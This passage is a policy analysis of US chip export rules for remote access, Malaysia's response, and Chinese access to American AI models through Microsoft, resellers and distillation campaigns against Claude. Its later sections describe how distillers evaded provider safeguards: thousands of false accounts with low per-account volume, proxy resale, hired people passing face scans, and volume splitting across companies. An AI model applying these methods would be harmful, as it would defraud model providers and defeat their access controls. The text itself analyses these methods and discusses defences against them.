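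A fast reply is therefore good proof that the chip is nearby, if nobody can copy the key. Ordinary network delays could explain a slow reply, so it proves little. A chip that never replies might be in China, broken or switched off, so someone still has to investigate. The method also doesn't show who is using the chip, so a cluster in Johor used entirely by ByteDance would pass every check.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could track its chips. The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. The physics of tracking is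 simple, but protecting the cryptographic key from an owner who has the chip in a workshop is probably harder.

Congressional leaders plan to attach the bill, and two others on chips and chipmaking equipment, to the annual defence act. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December 2026. The bill was not yet law on 5 December. If Congress passes the March text this month, Commerce will have until about December 2027 to impose the requirement. It would apply to chips exported or transferred after that, so the hardware that Megaspeed and others already hold could stay untracked unless it is transferred.

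## The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule requiring a licence to supply advanced AI chips to foreign data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It took effect three days later. Since 2023 the headquarters test had applied only to the company receiving the chips, so an independent Malaysian cloud firm could buy them and rent them to ByteDance. The new rule applies the test to the cloud firm's customers as well.

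The rule is an *interim final rule*, so companies must obey it while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) collects comments, until 19 January 2027. According to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, over the Megaspeed scandal. The rule's authorship could affect enforcement, because BIS has to run a system that it didn't design.

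### A control on chips, not on cloud services

BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) says this apparent gap in BIS's authority helped the Remote Access Security Act pass the House. The Senate had not passed the bill when BIS acted, so the new rule had to rely on the agency's existing powers.

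The Bureau of Industry and Security cites the Export Control Reform Act as its authority to regulate exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and to restrict them for uses that threaten national security. These powers cover goods, so the November rule restricts chip exports according to their end use. If Nvidia ships 5,000 chips to Johor and knows that the data centre there will use them to supply ByteDance, Nvidia needs a licence for the shipment, but the data centre's rental contract with ByteDance still isn't an export.

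This makes the rule easier to defend in court than a direct ban on renting would have been. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it.

The legal argument is weaker for chips that a data centre already has. BIS's regulations treat a change in a chip's end use within one foreign country as a transfer, even if nobody moves the chip. Under the new rule, a Malaysian operator that bought chips to serve local banks and later rents them to ByteDance needs a licence for that change. The operator could reply that it is still using the chips to run a data centre, as it told the seller it would. A court might accept that, but few foreign cloud firms would want to sue the agency that decides whether they get more chips.

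### How much is 12 million TPP?

The rule applies when a data centre provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each.

It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. If a Blackwell B200 counts as 2.5 H100s, it has a TPP of about 39,500, and about 304 of them would exceed the threshold. Nvidia sells Blackwells in racks of 72, each with a TPP of about 2.8 million, so it takes five racks to exceed the threshold. At the 4-bit speed Nvidia has advertised for Rubin, its next generation, one rack would have a TPP of 14.4 million and could exceed the threshold by itself.

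To estimate what a company could train on 760 H100s, assume that each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its theoretical peak on 16-bit numbers. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so the total is:

760 × 4 × 10^14 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.4 × 10^24 operations

The total would be 1.8 × 10^24 operations at 30 percent of the peak and 2.9 × 10^24 at 50 percent. Training DeepSeek V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, so a company just under the threshold could complete a training run of that size in about 114 days. A run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years.

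Fine-tuning is much easier to do below the threshold. The extra training that turned V3 into R1 took roughly 140,000 chip-hours, which 760 H100s can provide in about eight days. The threshold limits how much computing power a customer has at one time, not how long the customer keeps it, so a company could do this kind of work all year without its supplier needing a licence under the end-use control.

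All the main rentals reported before the rule were above the threshold. The smallest, by the unnamed company in Malaysia, was three times the threshold, INF Tech's was nearly eight times, and ByteDance's planned cluster was almost 120 times. Shenzhen University's cloud account was far below it. The threshold therefore separates large developers from small research users fairly well, and cloud firms do not have to apply for a licence each time a Chinese student rents a few chips.

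### Adding up customers and sites

Suppose a data centre in Osaka rents 500 H100s to each of three unrelated Chinese start-ups. Each start-up rents 7.9 million TPP, and together they rent 23.7 million. Whether the data centre's supplier needs a licence depends on whether the rule adds the customers' totals together.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses wording that could mean either counting each customer separately or adding them together. The control on exports refers to computing power provided to "an entity" headquartered in China or another covered place, which suggests separate counts. The passage on later changes of use refers to significant volumes supplied to "companies", which suggests a combined total. The combined total is probably the better reading, because the threshold applies to the data centre and BIS calls the measure "aggregate". A careful operator will assume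 that all its Chinese customers count towards one total, at least until BIS clarifies the point.

The rule adds sites together if they are *linked data centres*. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the threshold by putting 400 H100s in each of two buildings and running them as one cluster. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider whether BIS would treat them as one, and whether to keep computing power for Chinese customers separate from the rest.

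A Chinese company might instead rent from several unconnected operators, each below the threshold. Four sites with 750 H100s each would have 3,000 chips, which could complete a run the size of DeepSeek V3 in 29 days if they worked together perfectly. But training one model normally requires all the chips to combine their results every few seconds. Suppose a model has 600 billion weights and each update takes two bytes per weight, or 1.2 terabytes. Sending that over a very fast long-distance line, at 100 gigabits a second, takes 96 seconds. If the chips calculate for 10 seconds between exchanges, they would be idle about 90 percent of the time.

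Researchers have trained smaller models across distant sites by exchanging updates less often, so this obstacle may shrink. But sites that cooperate closely enough to train one model may count as linked. A run of 10^26 operations in 90 days would also need about 32,000 H100s even with no losses, spread across at least 43 separate sites, and a company would have trouble hiding that many contracts.

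Splitting work across sites helps much more when the sites don't need to exchange data constantly. A company can run copies of a finished model at ten sites, each answering its own users, and it can divide up small experiments in the same way. BIS said it wanted to restrict computing power used for "training or running" advanced models. The threshold is a good barrier to the largest training runs but a much weaker barrier to running models.

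### What a supplier has to know

An exporter needs a licence under the end-use control only if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data centre serving Chinese companies above the threshold. As elsewhere in US export law, deliberately ignoring the signs offers little protection. The control also covers indirect access, so an exporter still needs a licence if it knows that ByteDance will use the data centre through a reseller.

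BIS expects chip exporters, data centres and foreign foundries to investigate their customers thoroughly, including whether people in China directly or indirectly own or control them. The licence requirement, however, depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A company with several large Chinese shareholders but a real head office in Singapore is therefore not automatically covered, but its ownership is a reason for the supplier to ask more questions.

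The usual exception for foreign products with little American content doesn't apply to the new control, according to Morrison Foerster. A Taiwanese firm that builds Nvidia chips into its own servers can't avoid the control by arguing that the chips are only a small part of the machine.

### Ninety days for existing suppliers

A data centre that was already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold must get a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date. If it carries on without one, it will "face future export restrictions". Some shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have a separate 30-day grace period.

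The threat of future restrictions should worry an operator that wants to buy Nvidia's next chips much more than one that has just filled its data center. If the full data center has one large Chinese customer that has signed for several years, its operator might earn more by keeping the contract than by staying eligible for new hardware. BIS could add that operator to the Entity List, but it couldn't remove the chips already installed.

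The rule also leaves Chinese companies with the models they have already trained. BIS used it to repeal the AI Diffusion Rule, including a control on exporting the weights of the largest closed models that was never enforced. A Chinese developer that finishes training a model in Johor before February can move the weights to China without needing a licence under that control.

### Licences and recommendation systems

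BIS will decide each licence application for remote access on its merits, which is more lenient than the presumption of refusal for purchases. Alibaba's subsidiary in Malaysia would probably fail to get a licence to buy Blackwells, but an independent firm might get one to rent them to Alibaba.

The difference makes some sense, because a cloud firm can end a rental. BIS could approve a hospital's project and refuse a military contractor's, or put a time limit on an approval. But it could also approve nearly everything. Licence applications are generally confidential, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether the rule seriously restricts access or is mostly paperwork.

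The control doesn't apply to *commercial recommender systems*, which suggest products in an online shop or choose the next video on a social network. BIS says these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. Without the exemption, the rule would have affected the ordinary business of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and other large internet companies.

It also gives those companies a plausible explanation for renting a very large cluster, since the chips that rank videos can usually train a language model too. Suppose ByteDance rents 36,000 B200s and exempt work doesn't count towards the threshold. To stay under the threshold, ByteDance would have to fit its other work on about 300 chips and use more than 99 percent of the cluster for recommendations. A cloud firm could find it hard to check how the chips were being used without examining the customer's software. It might notice one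 enormous job running for weeks, but contracts and privacy promises may limit how closely it can look.

### Five countries with a separate licence requirement

The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS says these countries have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

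Companies headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, are exempt from this requirement if the supplier files monthly reports, but they still need to comply with the end-use control. The table shows how the two parts work together for new chips.

| Data centre | Customer | Licence needed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malaysian firm in Johor | Malaysian hospital | Yes, because of the country |
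| American firm in Johor | Malaysian hospital | No, if the supplier files reports |
| American firm in Johor | Chinese AI developer, above the threshold | Yes, because of the end use |
| Japanese firm in Osaka | Chinese AI developer, above the threshold | Yes, because of the end use |
| Japanese firm in Osaka | Chinese AI developer, below the threshold | No |
| American firm in Virginia | Chinese AI developer, any size | No, because nobody exports the chips |

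The end-use control applies worldwide, so a Chinese customer can't evade it by moving from Malaysia to Japan. Depositors evaded the 2009 tax treaties with that kind of move. The separate requirement for five countries is easier to evade, because a smuggler can order chips through a sixth country until the secretary adds that country.

The exemption for American firms has a reasonable security rationale, since US authorities can inspect their records and fine them. It also gives Amazon and Microsoft an advantage over local competitors, which have to wait for licences. The charges against a co-founder of Supermicro suggest that American ownership may not prevent diversion.

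BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion. The United States could restrict imports from their countries, require more chip licences or lower their status in the export control system. It could also put the people and companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. Governments would likely take these penalties seriously, but BIS doesn't say how much evasion a government must tolerate to incur them. A country could respond with token measures, such as a few raids, just as tax havens once signed treaties with one another.

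### Malaysia's response

Malaysia has a lot at stake because its data centres have drawn nearly $100 billion in investment since 2021 (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). On 18 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said operators should comply. He also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and how data centres that serve third parties would be treated (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). His ministry planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once the United States officially communicated the requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026).

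The next day a deputy minister told parliament that the government would review chip shipments for illegal re-exports, with help from customs and other enforcement agencies (Alhadjri and Zain (2026), in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

By December the government was less accommodating. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The concession is smaller than it may seem, because American firms are already exempt from the country-based licence and the non-American investors he wants to protect are the ones who need it. Nvidia is still bound by American law, so his objection can't make BIS approve a shipment. But American inspectors need Malaysia's permission to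 visit a data centre, and Malaysian officials could make their work slow and difficult.

Johari asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that Malaysian authorities were struggling to enforce the rules because they lacked proper records of chip customers. Malaysia's 2025 permit system covers chips leaving or passing through the country, so officials can't use it alone to identify who imported the chips that stay.

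Washington's response to the request will be a good indication of how seriously it takes cooperation. Nvidia has sales records, and BIS will receive licence applications and monthly reports, while Malaysia has the customs officers and the power to enter buildings. Neither government can enforce the rule well without the other's information. Confidentiality rules may limit what BIS can share, but Washington would find it hard to justify threatening Malaysia for tolerating evasion while refusing to identify the importers.

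### Were the earlier rentals legal?

BIS also made claims in the rule about the legal status of past deployments in data centres that had served Chinese companies before November 2026. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". A finding that one old shipment was illegal could cause trouble for the owner, its lenders and its maintenance contractors, because the ban on knowingly dealing with illegally shipped goods covers them all.

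The headquarters test requires a licence to export advanced chips "for" a company headquartered in China. If a Malaysian firm bought 36,000 chips only because ByteDance had agreed to rent all of them for years, a prosecutor could argue that the chips were exported "for" ByteDance. The argument is much weaker against a cloud firm that has hundreds of customers and did not buy its chips because of a Chinese company.

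BIS's own opinions on cloud computing give the operators a strong reply. According to Wiley Rein's summary, before the November rule, export controls did not bar data centres from providing remote access to places where shipping the same chips would require a licence. The May 2026 guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) also let bona fide operators keep using their chips. BIS itself calls the November control "new", and it would have had little reason to write it if all these rentals had already needed licences.

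The operators probably have the better case, except where they lied to a supplier or acted as a front for the Chinese customer. BIS might still prefer to leave the question open, because an operator worried about its old purchases has a reason to apply for a licence before February.

### How well the design covers the gap

The rule is well designed to prevent the arrangement that worried officials most, in which a Chinese company trains a leading model on a large foreign cluster. It covers the real customer even if an independent firm owns the chips, and it still applies if the customer arrives after the chips are delivered. The supplier also has a reason to comply, because it will probably want more American chips. BIS can now refuse to license such a cluster, whereas under the customer-check proposal of January 2024 officials would only have learned about it.

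The clearest remaining gap is inside the United States, where BIS would probably need the Remote Access Security Act before it could require licences for rentals. If Chinese customers switch to renting chips there, the rule will have made it easier for the United States to monitor their use and cut them off, without reducing their computing power.

Hidden owners remain a problem abroad. On paper, the rule covers a customer like the shell company through which Alibaba used Megaspeed's chips, because Alibaba is the ultimate parent, but someone has to trace the ownership. The experiments with shell companies and banks give little reason to expect ordinary customer checks to do so reliably. Unlike a bank, a cloud firm can see that a supposedly small Singaporean company is using thousands of chips, but it may have a strong commercial reason not to investigate.

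Chips made entirely outside the reach of American law are a smaller gap for now. The rule keeps the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so US controls can still cover a processor designed in Britain and made in Taiwan with American tools. The main exceptions would be Chinese-made chips, though BIS's 2025 warning about Huawei's Ascend processors applies to some of those. China has had few of these chips to spare for data centres abroad, but tighter limits on Nvidia rentals will increase demand for them.

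Enforcement capacity may matter more than the rule's wording. BIS had one officer for the region in 2023. At one data centre a week, a single officer would need more than two years to visit each of Malaysia's 117 approved projects once. Each visit would involve more than counting chips, because the officer would have to check contracts, billing records and network logs for breaches of the end-use control. BIS also has to process licences for five countries that mostly did not need them before. If applications take many months, the delays will also hurt customers with no connection to China, and their governments will have a good reason to resist the rule.

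### Early effects

By 5 December 2026 the rule had been in force for 16 days, far too short a time to show whether Chinese companies were renting less. Existing suppliers still had more than two months to obtain licences, so a ByteDance cluster running normally in Johor would not yet be evidence that the rule had failed. The first effects were administrative, as Malaysia began reviewing shipments and asked for importers' names, and lawyers told data-centre operators to re-examine their customers.

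The rule should affect new shipments sooner than existing rentals. Suppliers that know their chips are for a large Chinese customer already need a licence, and many will probably delay the sale rather than risk a penalty. But a fall in exports to Malaysia this winter would be hard to interpret, because the country-based requirement will also delay chips for hospitals and banks.

The largest known clusters will provide the most informative evidence after 17 February. Their operators could obtain licences, replace their Chinese customers or keep serving them without a licence. If BIS takes no action against operators that continue without a licence, others will conclude that it won't enforce the deadline.

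## Access to restricted models through cloud partners and resellers, 2024 to 2026

Under the November rule, ByteDance may lose some of the Nvidia chips it rents abroad, but it can still buy access to OpenAI's models from Microsoft. A customer can send questions to a leading model over the internet without having the chips to train one or a copy of its weights. Businesses usually do this through an *application programming interface* (API), which lets their software send requests to a model and receive its replies.

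US law does not restrict most of this trade. BIS does not treat API access to a model as something it controls, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security. OpenAI and Anthropic exclude users in China through their terms of service. They can sue customers who break those terms or close their accounts, but breaking the terms is not in itself a crime.

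The government intervened once, by putting export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic announced on 30 June 2026 that officials had lifted the controls. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) argues that they would probably have stopped Chinese companies from copying the models, but only because they also kept nearly everyone else from using the models.

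### OpenAI's block and Microsoft's customers

In June 2024 OpenAI warned developers in China that it would block API traffic from places where it did not offer its services. These included mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Lu's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China*. Developers in China had been reaching the models through proxies, servers that forward a request and hide its origin. The block began on 9 July.

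Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and kept serving some of the places OpenAI had blocked. Its Hong Kong office said "eligible customers" could keep using models that ran outside the territory, according to South China Morning Post's *Microsoft maintains AI services in Hong Kong*. Microsoft added that OpenAI, as an independent company, "makes its own decisions". In mainland China, where a local partner called 21Vianet operates Azure, three customers said they had access to the models, according to Liu and Osawa's *OpenAI’s China Ban Doesn’t Apply to Microsoft’s Azure China*. *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere* reports that Microsoft also published a guide to switching from OpenAI's API to the 21Vianet service. OpenAI did not explain the timing of its block beyond pointing to its list of supported countries.

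That October, Microsoft cited "local regulatory requirements" and stopped serving individual developers on the mainland, but kept its business customers (Feng, *Microsoft closes Azure subscription for individuals to access OpenAI in mainland China*). Individuals thus lost their only legitimate way to use the API, while companies such as ByteDance kept it. By June 2026 ByteDance was on track to spend more than $1 billion a year with Microsoft, according to Bloomberg's sources in *Microsoft Makes Big AI Inroads in China by Selling OpenAI Models* (Bloomberg Law, 2026). That sum includes ordinary cloud services, so it doesn't show how much ByteDance spends on OpenAI's models. Entarabi, relaying the same investigation, says that Chinese customers reach the models through data centres in Singapore and elsewhere and face no extra scrutiny.

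The largest Chinese companies could still get OpenAI's models from Microsoft without breaking a law or deceiving anyone. Microsoft (2026) describes its right to use and sell the models as an exclusive licence, and OpenAI's country list covers only what OpenAI itself sells. OpenAI could have closed this gap by writing the same list into Microsoft's licence, but the public record doesn't show whether it ever asked to. The block mostly affected small developers who had been disguising their location.

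### The Pentagon and OpenAI's military ban

OpenAI's usage policy once forbade "military and warfare" uses of its models. In June 2023 Microsoft began offering the models to American government agencies, and an official at the Defense Technical Information Center, which collects and shares military research, confirmed that the centre would experiment with them (Bloomberg News, *Microsoft Is Bringing OpenAI’s GPT-4 AI Model to US Government Agencies*, 2023).

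The episode drew more attention in March 2026, when Wired reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Pentagon had tested OpenAI's models through Microsoft during the ban. According to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*, Microsoft confirmed that its service was available to the government in 2023 under Microsoft's terms, but did not say when the Pentagon got access. Microsoft's confirmation makes the report easy to believe and suggests that at least some of the testing was closer to office work than to combat.

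In October 2023, Microsoft showed Pentagon staff a presentation suggesting that DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, could make pictures for training battle management systems, the software commanders use to follow a battle and direct their forces. Microsoft told The Intercept that this was only a potential use and that the work had not begun (*Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military*, 2024). OpenAI told The Intercept that it had no part in the presentation, had sold nothing to the Defense Department and did not allow anyone to use its tools to develop weapons. But Microsoft also said that its own usage policies would apply if the Pentagon bought OpenAI's tools from Microsoft, which would mean that OpenAI's ban did not bind the Pentagon.

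Fortune (2025) reports that Israel's military bought OpenAI's models through Azure. OpenAI replied that it had no partnership with that military. Both statements can be true, because a developer that sells through a partner may have no partnership with the customers who use its models.

OpenAI never publicly closed this gap. It dropped the blanket ban in January 2024, as The Intercept (2024) first reported, and in June 2025 it announced its own Pentagon pilot worth up to $200 million. The 2024 policy kept a narrower ban on developing weapons, but whether a Microsoft customer has to obey that ban also depends on Microsoft's contract.

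### Anthropic's ownership rule

In 2024 OpenAI blocked requests based on where they came from. In September 2025 Anthropic added a restriction based on ownership. Its new terms exclude any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions such as China (Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025)). Anthropic said some groups had kept using Claude through subsidiaries in other countries.

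The table compares a check on location alone with Anthropic's terms, which use both tests.

| Customer | Location alone | Location and ownership |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese company in Shanghai | Blocked | Blocked |
| Its wholly owned subsidiary in Singapore | Allowed | Blocked |
| French company's office in Shanghai | Blocked | Blocked |
| Singaporean company, 40 percent Chinese-owned | Allowed | Probably allowed |
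| Independent Singaporean firm secretly reselling to Chinese customers | Allowed | Allowed until Anthropic finds out |

The fourth row is uncertain because Anthropic's statement refers to ownership structures that subject a company to "control" from an unsupported region, and a 40 percent shareholder can sometimes control a company. Anthropic's ownership threshold also differs slightly from that of BIS's suspended Affiliates Rule, which starts at exactly 50 percent.

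An ownership test is harder to evade than a location test. A user can appear to be in Singapore by routing traffic through a server there, but changing a company's owner takes paperwork, and lying about who owns it is more serious than faking a location. However, Anthropic has to identify the owner, which banks with far more experience have done badly. The rule also excludes harmless customers, such as a Chinese-owned hotel chain in Thailand that wants help with bookings.

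*Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (Semafor, 2025) reports that an Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* the company would lose revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Semafor calls Anthropic the first American AI company to restrict sales in this way. OpenAI and Microsoft don't have the same rule, so a Chinese subsidiary that Anthropic turns away can buy a comparable model elsewhere. If they adopted it, ByteDance would lose its access through Azure.

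### Millions of exchanges with Claude

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using false accounts to distil Claude's abilities into their own models. In June it made a larger accusation against Alibaba in a letter to American lawmakers. The numbers below come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and Uren's account of the letter. An exchange is one request and its reply.

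| Company | Exchanges | Abilities sought |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically "safe" replies |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Coding, using tools, understanding images |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, using tools |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Not given in Uren's account |

The first three together used about 24,000 accounts. Operators whom Anthropic linked to Alibaba used more than 25,000 between 22 April and 5 June. If those accounts shared the work evenly, each handled about 1,150 exchanges in 45 days, or 26 a day. A programmer could easily send that many, so a cap on each account would not have stopped the campaign. Anthropic says it looks instead for similar requests arriving from many accounts at once.

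Anthropic attributed the February campaigns to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax with "high confidence". It says that technical details of the requests led to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says that MiniMax's activity matched the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

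None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. Alibaba had not responded to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime. He called distillation a common industry technique and said the accusations were meant to hold back China's progress.

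Outsiders can confirm only part of this. Anthropic did not publish its logs, though it says other companies saw the same actors on their own systems in some cases. OpenAI has also named Chinese companies, and Google has described similar activity without naming anyone, according to CNAS. These accounts make it very likely that large-scale distillation happens, but outsiders still can't check the count for a particular company or whether its managers ordered the work.

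The effect on Chinese models is much less certain. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges in the February accusation contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens in one stage of training its R1 model. CNAS compares the two estimates and concludes that even a third of the tokens in the exchanges would far exceed the number DeepSeek used in that stage.

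Lambert's estimate implies roughly 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, MiniMax got 130 billion to 325 billion tokens, 20 to 50 times the size of the R1 set, while DeepSeek got 1.5 billion to 3.75 billion, less than the R1 set. A small amount of well-chosen data can be valuable, and Anthropic may have missed other DeepSeek accounts, but the published numbers are much better evidence against MiniMax than against DeepSeek.

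To measure the benefit of distillation properly, a researcher would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, and nobody outside the Chinese companies has what is needed to do that. CNAS relies partly on indirect evidence, such as a Fudan University researcher who urged Chinese companies to give up their "reliance on shortcuts". It also admits that Chinese models could be strong in coding and mathematics either because of distillation or because developers chose to concentrate on those skills. Anthropic says that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on what these companies extracted from American models. That may be true, but it goes beyond the public evidence, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government was finding American "watermarks" in Chinese models, according to the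 Washington Examiner's *Washington’s anti-China tech strategy is built on a dangerous illusion*. A published test for such marks would help settle the matter.

People also disagree about whether distillation is wrong. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, points out that the US government defends American companies when they train on other people's writing without permission, but calls it an attack when Chinese companies train on American models' outputs. The false accounts are easier to condemn than the training. CNAS thinks using fraudulent credentials may be wire fraud or unauthorised computer access under American law, and either would be a crime whatever the user did with the outputs.

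### The trade in resold access

Anthropic says the Chinese companies reached Claude through commercial resellers and that one network ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once. The resellers also serve many ordinary customers. In one office building in Beijing's Haidian district, six of about 30 tenants sell access to American models, an occupant told The Information (*How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*). Sellers advertise openly and take payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, according to *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman and colleagues, 2026).

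Customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. Uren, drawing on research by Zilan Qian, reports that they pay 70 to 90 percent less than the official price, or $10 to $30 for $100 of Claude. Sellers can charge so little partly because they exploit free credits and split one subscription among several people. Some also sell records of their customers' conversations to Chinese developers, who can train models on them, so a student who asks Claude to correct an essay may unknowingly be supplying distillation data. Other sellers charge for a leading model but pass the question to a cheaper one.

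Estimates of the market's size vary widely. Markovic's *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (2026) gives the number as "over 10,800" in its summary, so the two figures probably count different things, and neither is a count of users. CNAS found that the leading Claude seller on Chinese shopping platforms had completed more than 50,000 transactions. Chainalysis surveyed 100 proxy services for *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) and found that 40 percent accepted cryptocurrency. It also found that payments from wallets it suspected of being Chinese rose after American companies released new models. Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, says its data can't show why the payments rose. It also describes the exclusion of Chinese users as a US government ban, although the exclusion comes mainly from the AI companies.

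### Identity checks and cloud privacy

AI companies can ask new customers for a phone number, a bank card, an identity document or a live face scan. Resellers have found ways past all of these, and some have recruited people in poor countries to complete the checks in person. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes this as exploiting the people who hand over their biometric data. A face scan at registration shows that a real person opened the account, but not who uses it afterwards.

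After the February campaigns, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, the groups whose programmes the false accounts had most often exploited. The Alibaba campaign began two months later and was larger than the earlier three combined. The increase may reflect better detection rather than a growing problem, but the new checks were not enough, and honest students and small companies now have to complete them too.

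Checks by the developer also miss customers who come through a cloud partner. When a company uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, Amazon receives the requests and promises not to share them with Anthropic, Claude's developer. Hospitals and law firms have good reason to want that promise, but because of it Anthropic may see little or nothing of a distillation campaign on Amazon's servers. Amazon has less reason to look for one, since it also earns money from hosting Chinese models. It would be sensible for the cloud firm to search for suspicious patterns itself and report only those.

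Lawful routing services such as OpenRouter let a software company reach many models through one connection and switch when one fails, but they also hide the final user from the model's developer. A ban on all resale would harm these services' ordinary customers, while illicit sellers already ignore the terms of service. Requiring routers to identify their large customers would burden other customers less, though CNAS notes that anyone can run free routing software privately, which leaves no intermediary company to question.

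### Sharing warnings

If four companies each investigated any pattern of requests that appeared 10,000 times, a distiller could send 8,000 similar requests to each, or 32,000 in total, without triggering an investigation. Sharing information about these requests would expose the campaign, and Anthropic says it already shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities.

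Companies are cautious about doing more because American competition law limits cooperation between rivals, and the Stored Communications Act restricts what a provider may disclose about its customers' messages and records. CNAS wants the government to confirm that companies may share warnings that leave out the messages themselves. Companies could exchange *hashes*, short codes computed from a request, as social networks do to find copies of terrorist videos. An ordinary hash changes completely if the sender alters one word, so the companies would need a kind that gives similar requests similar codes.

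CNAS suggests sharing warnings about suspected distillers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that already shares some information. Elon Musk's xAI was not a member when CNAS published its report in June 2026, so at least one large American developer would have been outside the system and still open to distillers. A mistaken warning could also get an innocent user banned by several companies at once, so any such scheme needs a way to appeal.

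*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic also introduced a feature in October 2026 that stops users from rewriting earlier parts of a conversation with Claude, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. The feature doesn't depend on knowing who the customer is, so a false identity doesn't get around it. It may inconvenience developers who edit conversations for ordinary reasons, and nobody has published evidence of how well it works.

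### Washington's response

The US government has mostly promised to act. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 described industrial-scale distillation by foreign companies, mainly Chinese, and offered to share information and explore ways to hold those companies accountable. The same week, a House committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish distillers. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the White House plan would frighten anyone. The Alibaba campaign began the day before the memorandum and continued for six weeks after it.

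In June, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had prepared to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List, but had held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. By mid-October it had listed no one over distillation, according to Zhou. A listing might achieve little anyway, because BIS doesn't count API access as a controlled item, so an American company could perhaps keep answering a listed company's requests. CNAS therefore recommends an emergency order forbidding Americans to provide AI services to named companies, followed by financial sanctions if the distillation continues. Such an order could also stop Microsoft from serving any of its Chinese customers that the president named.

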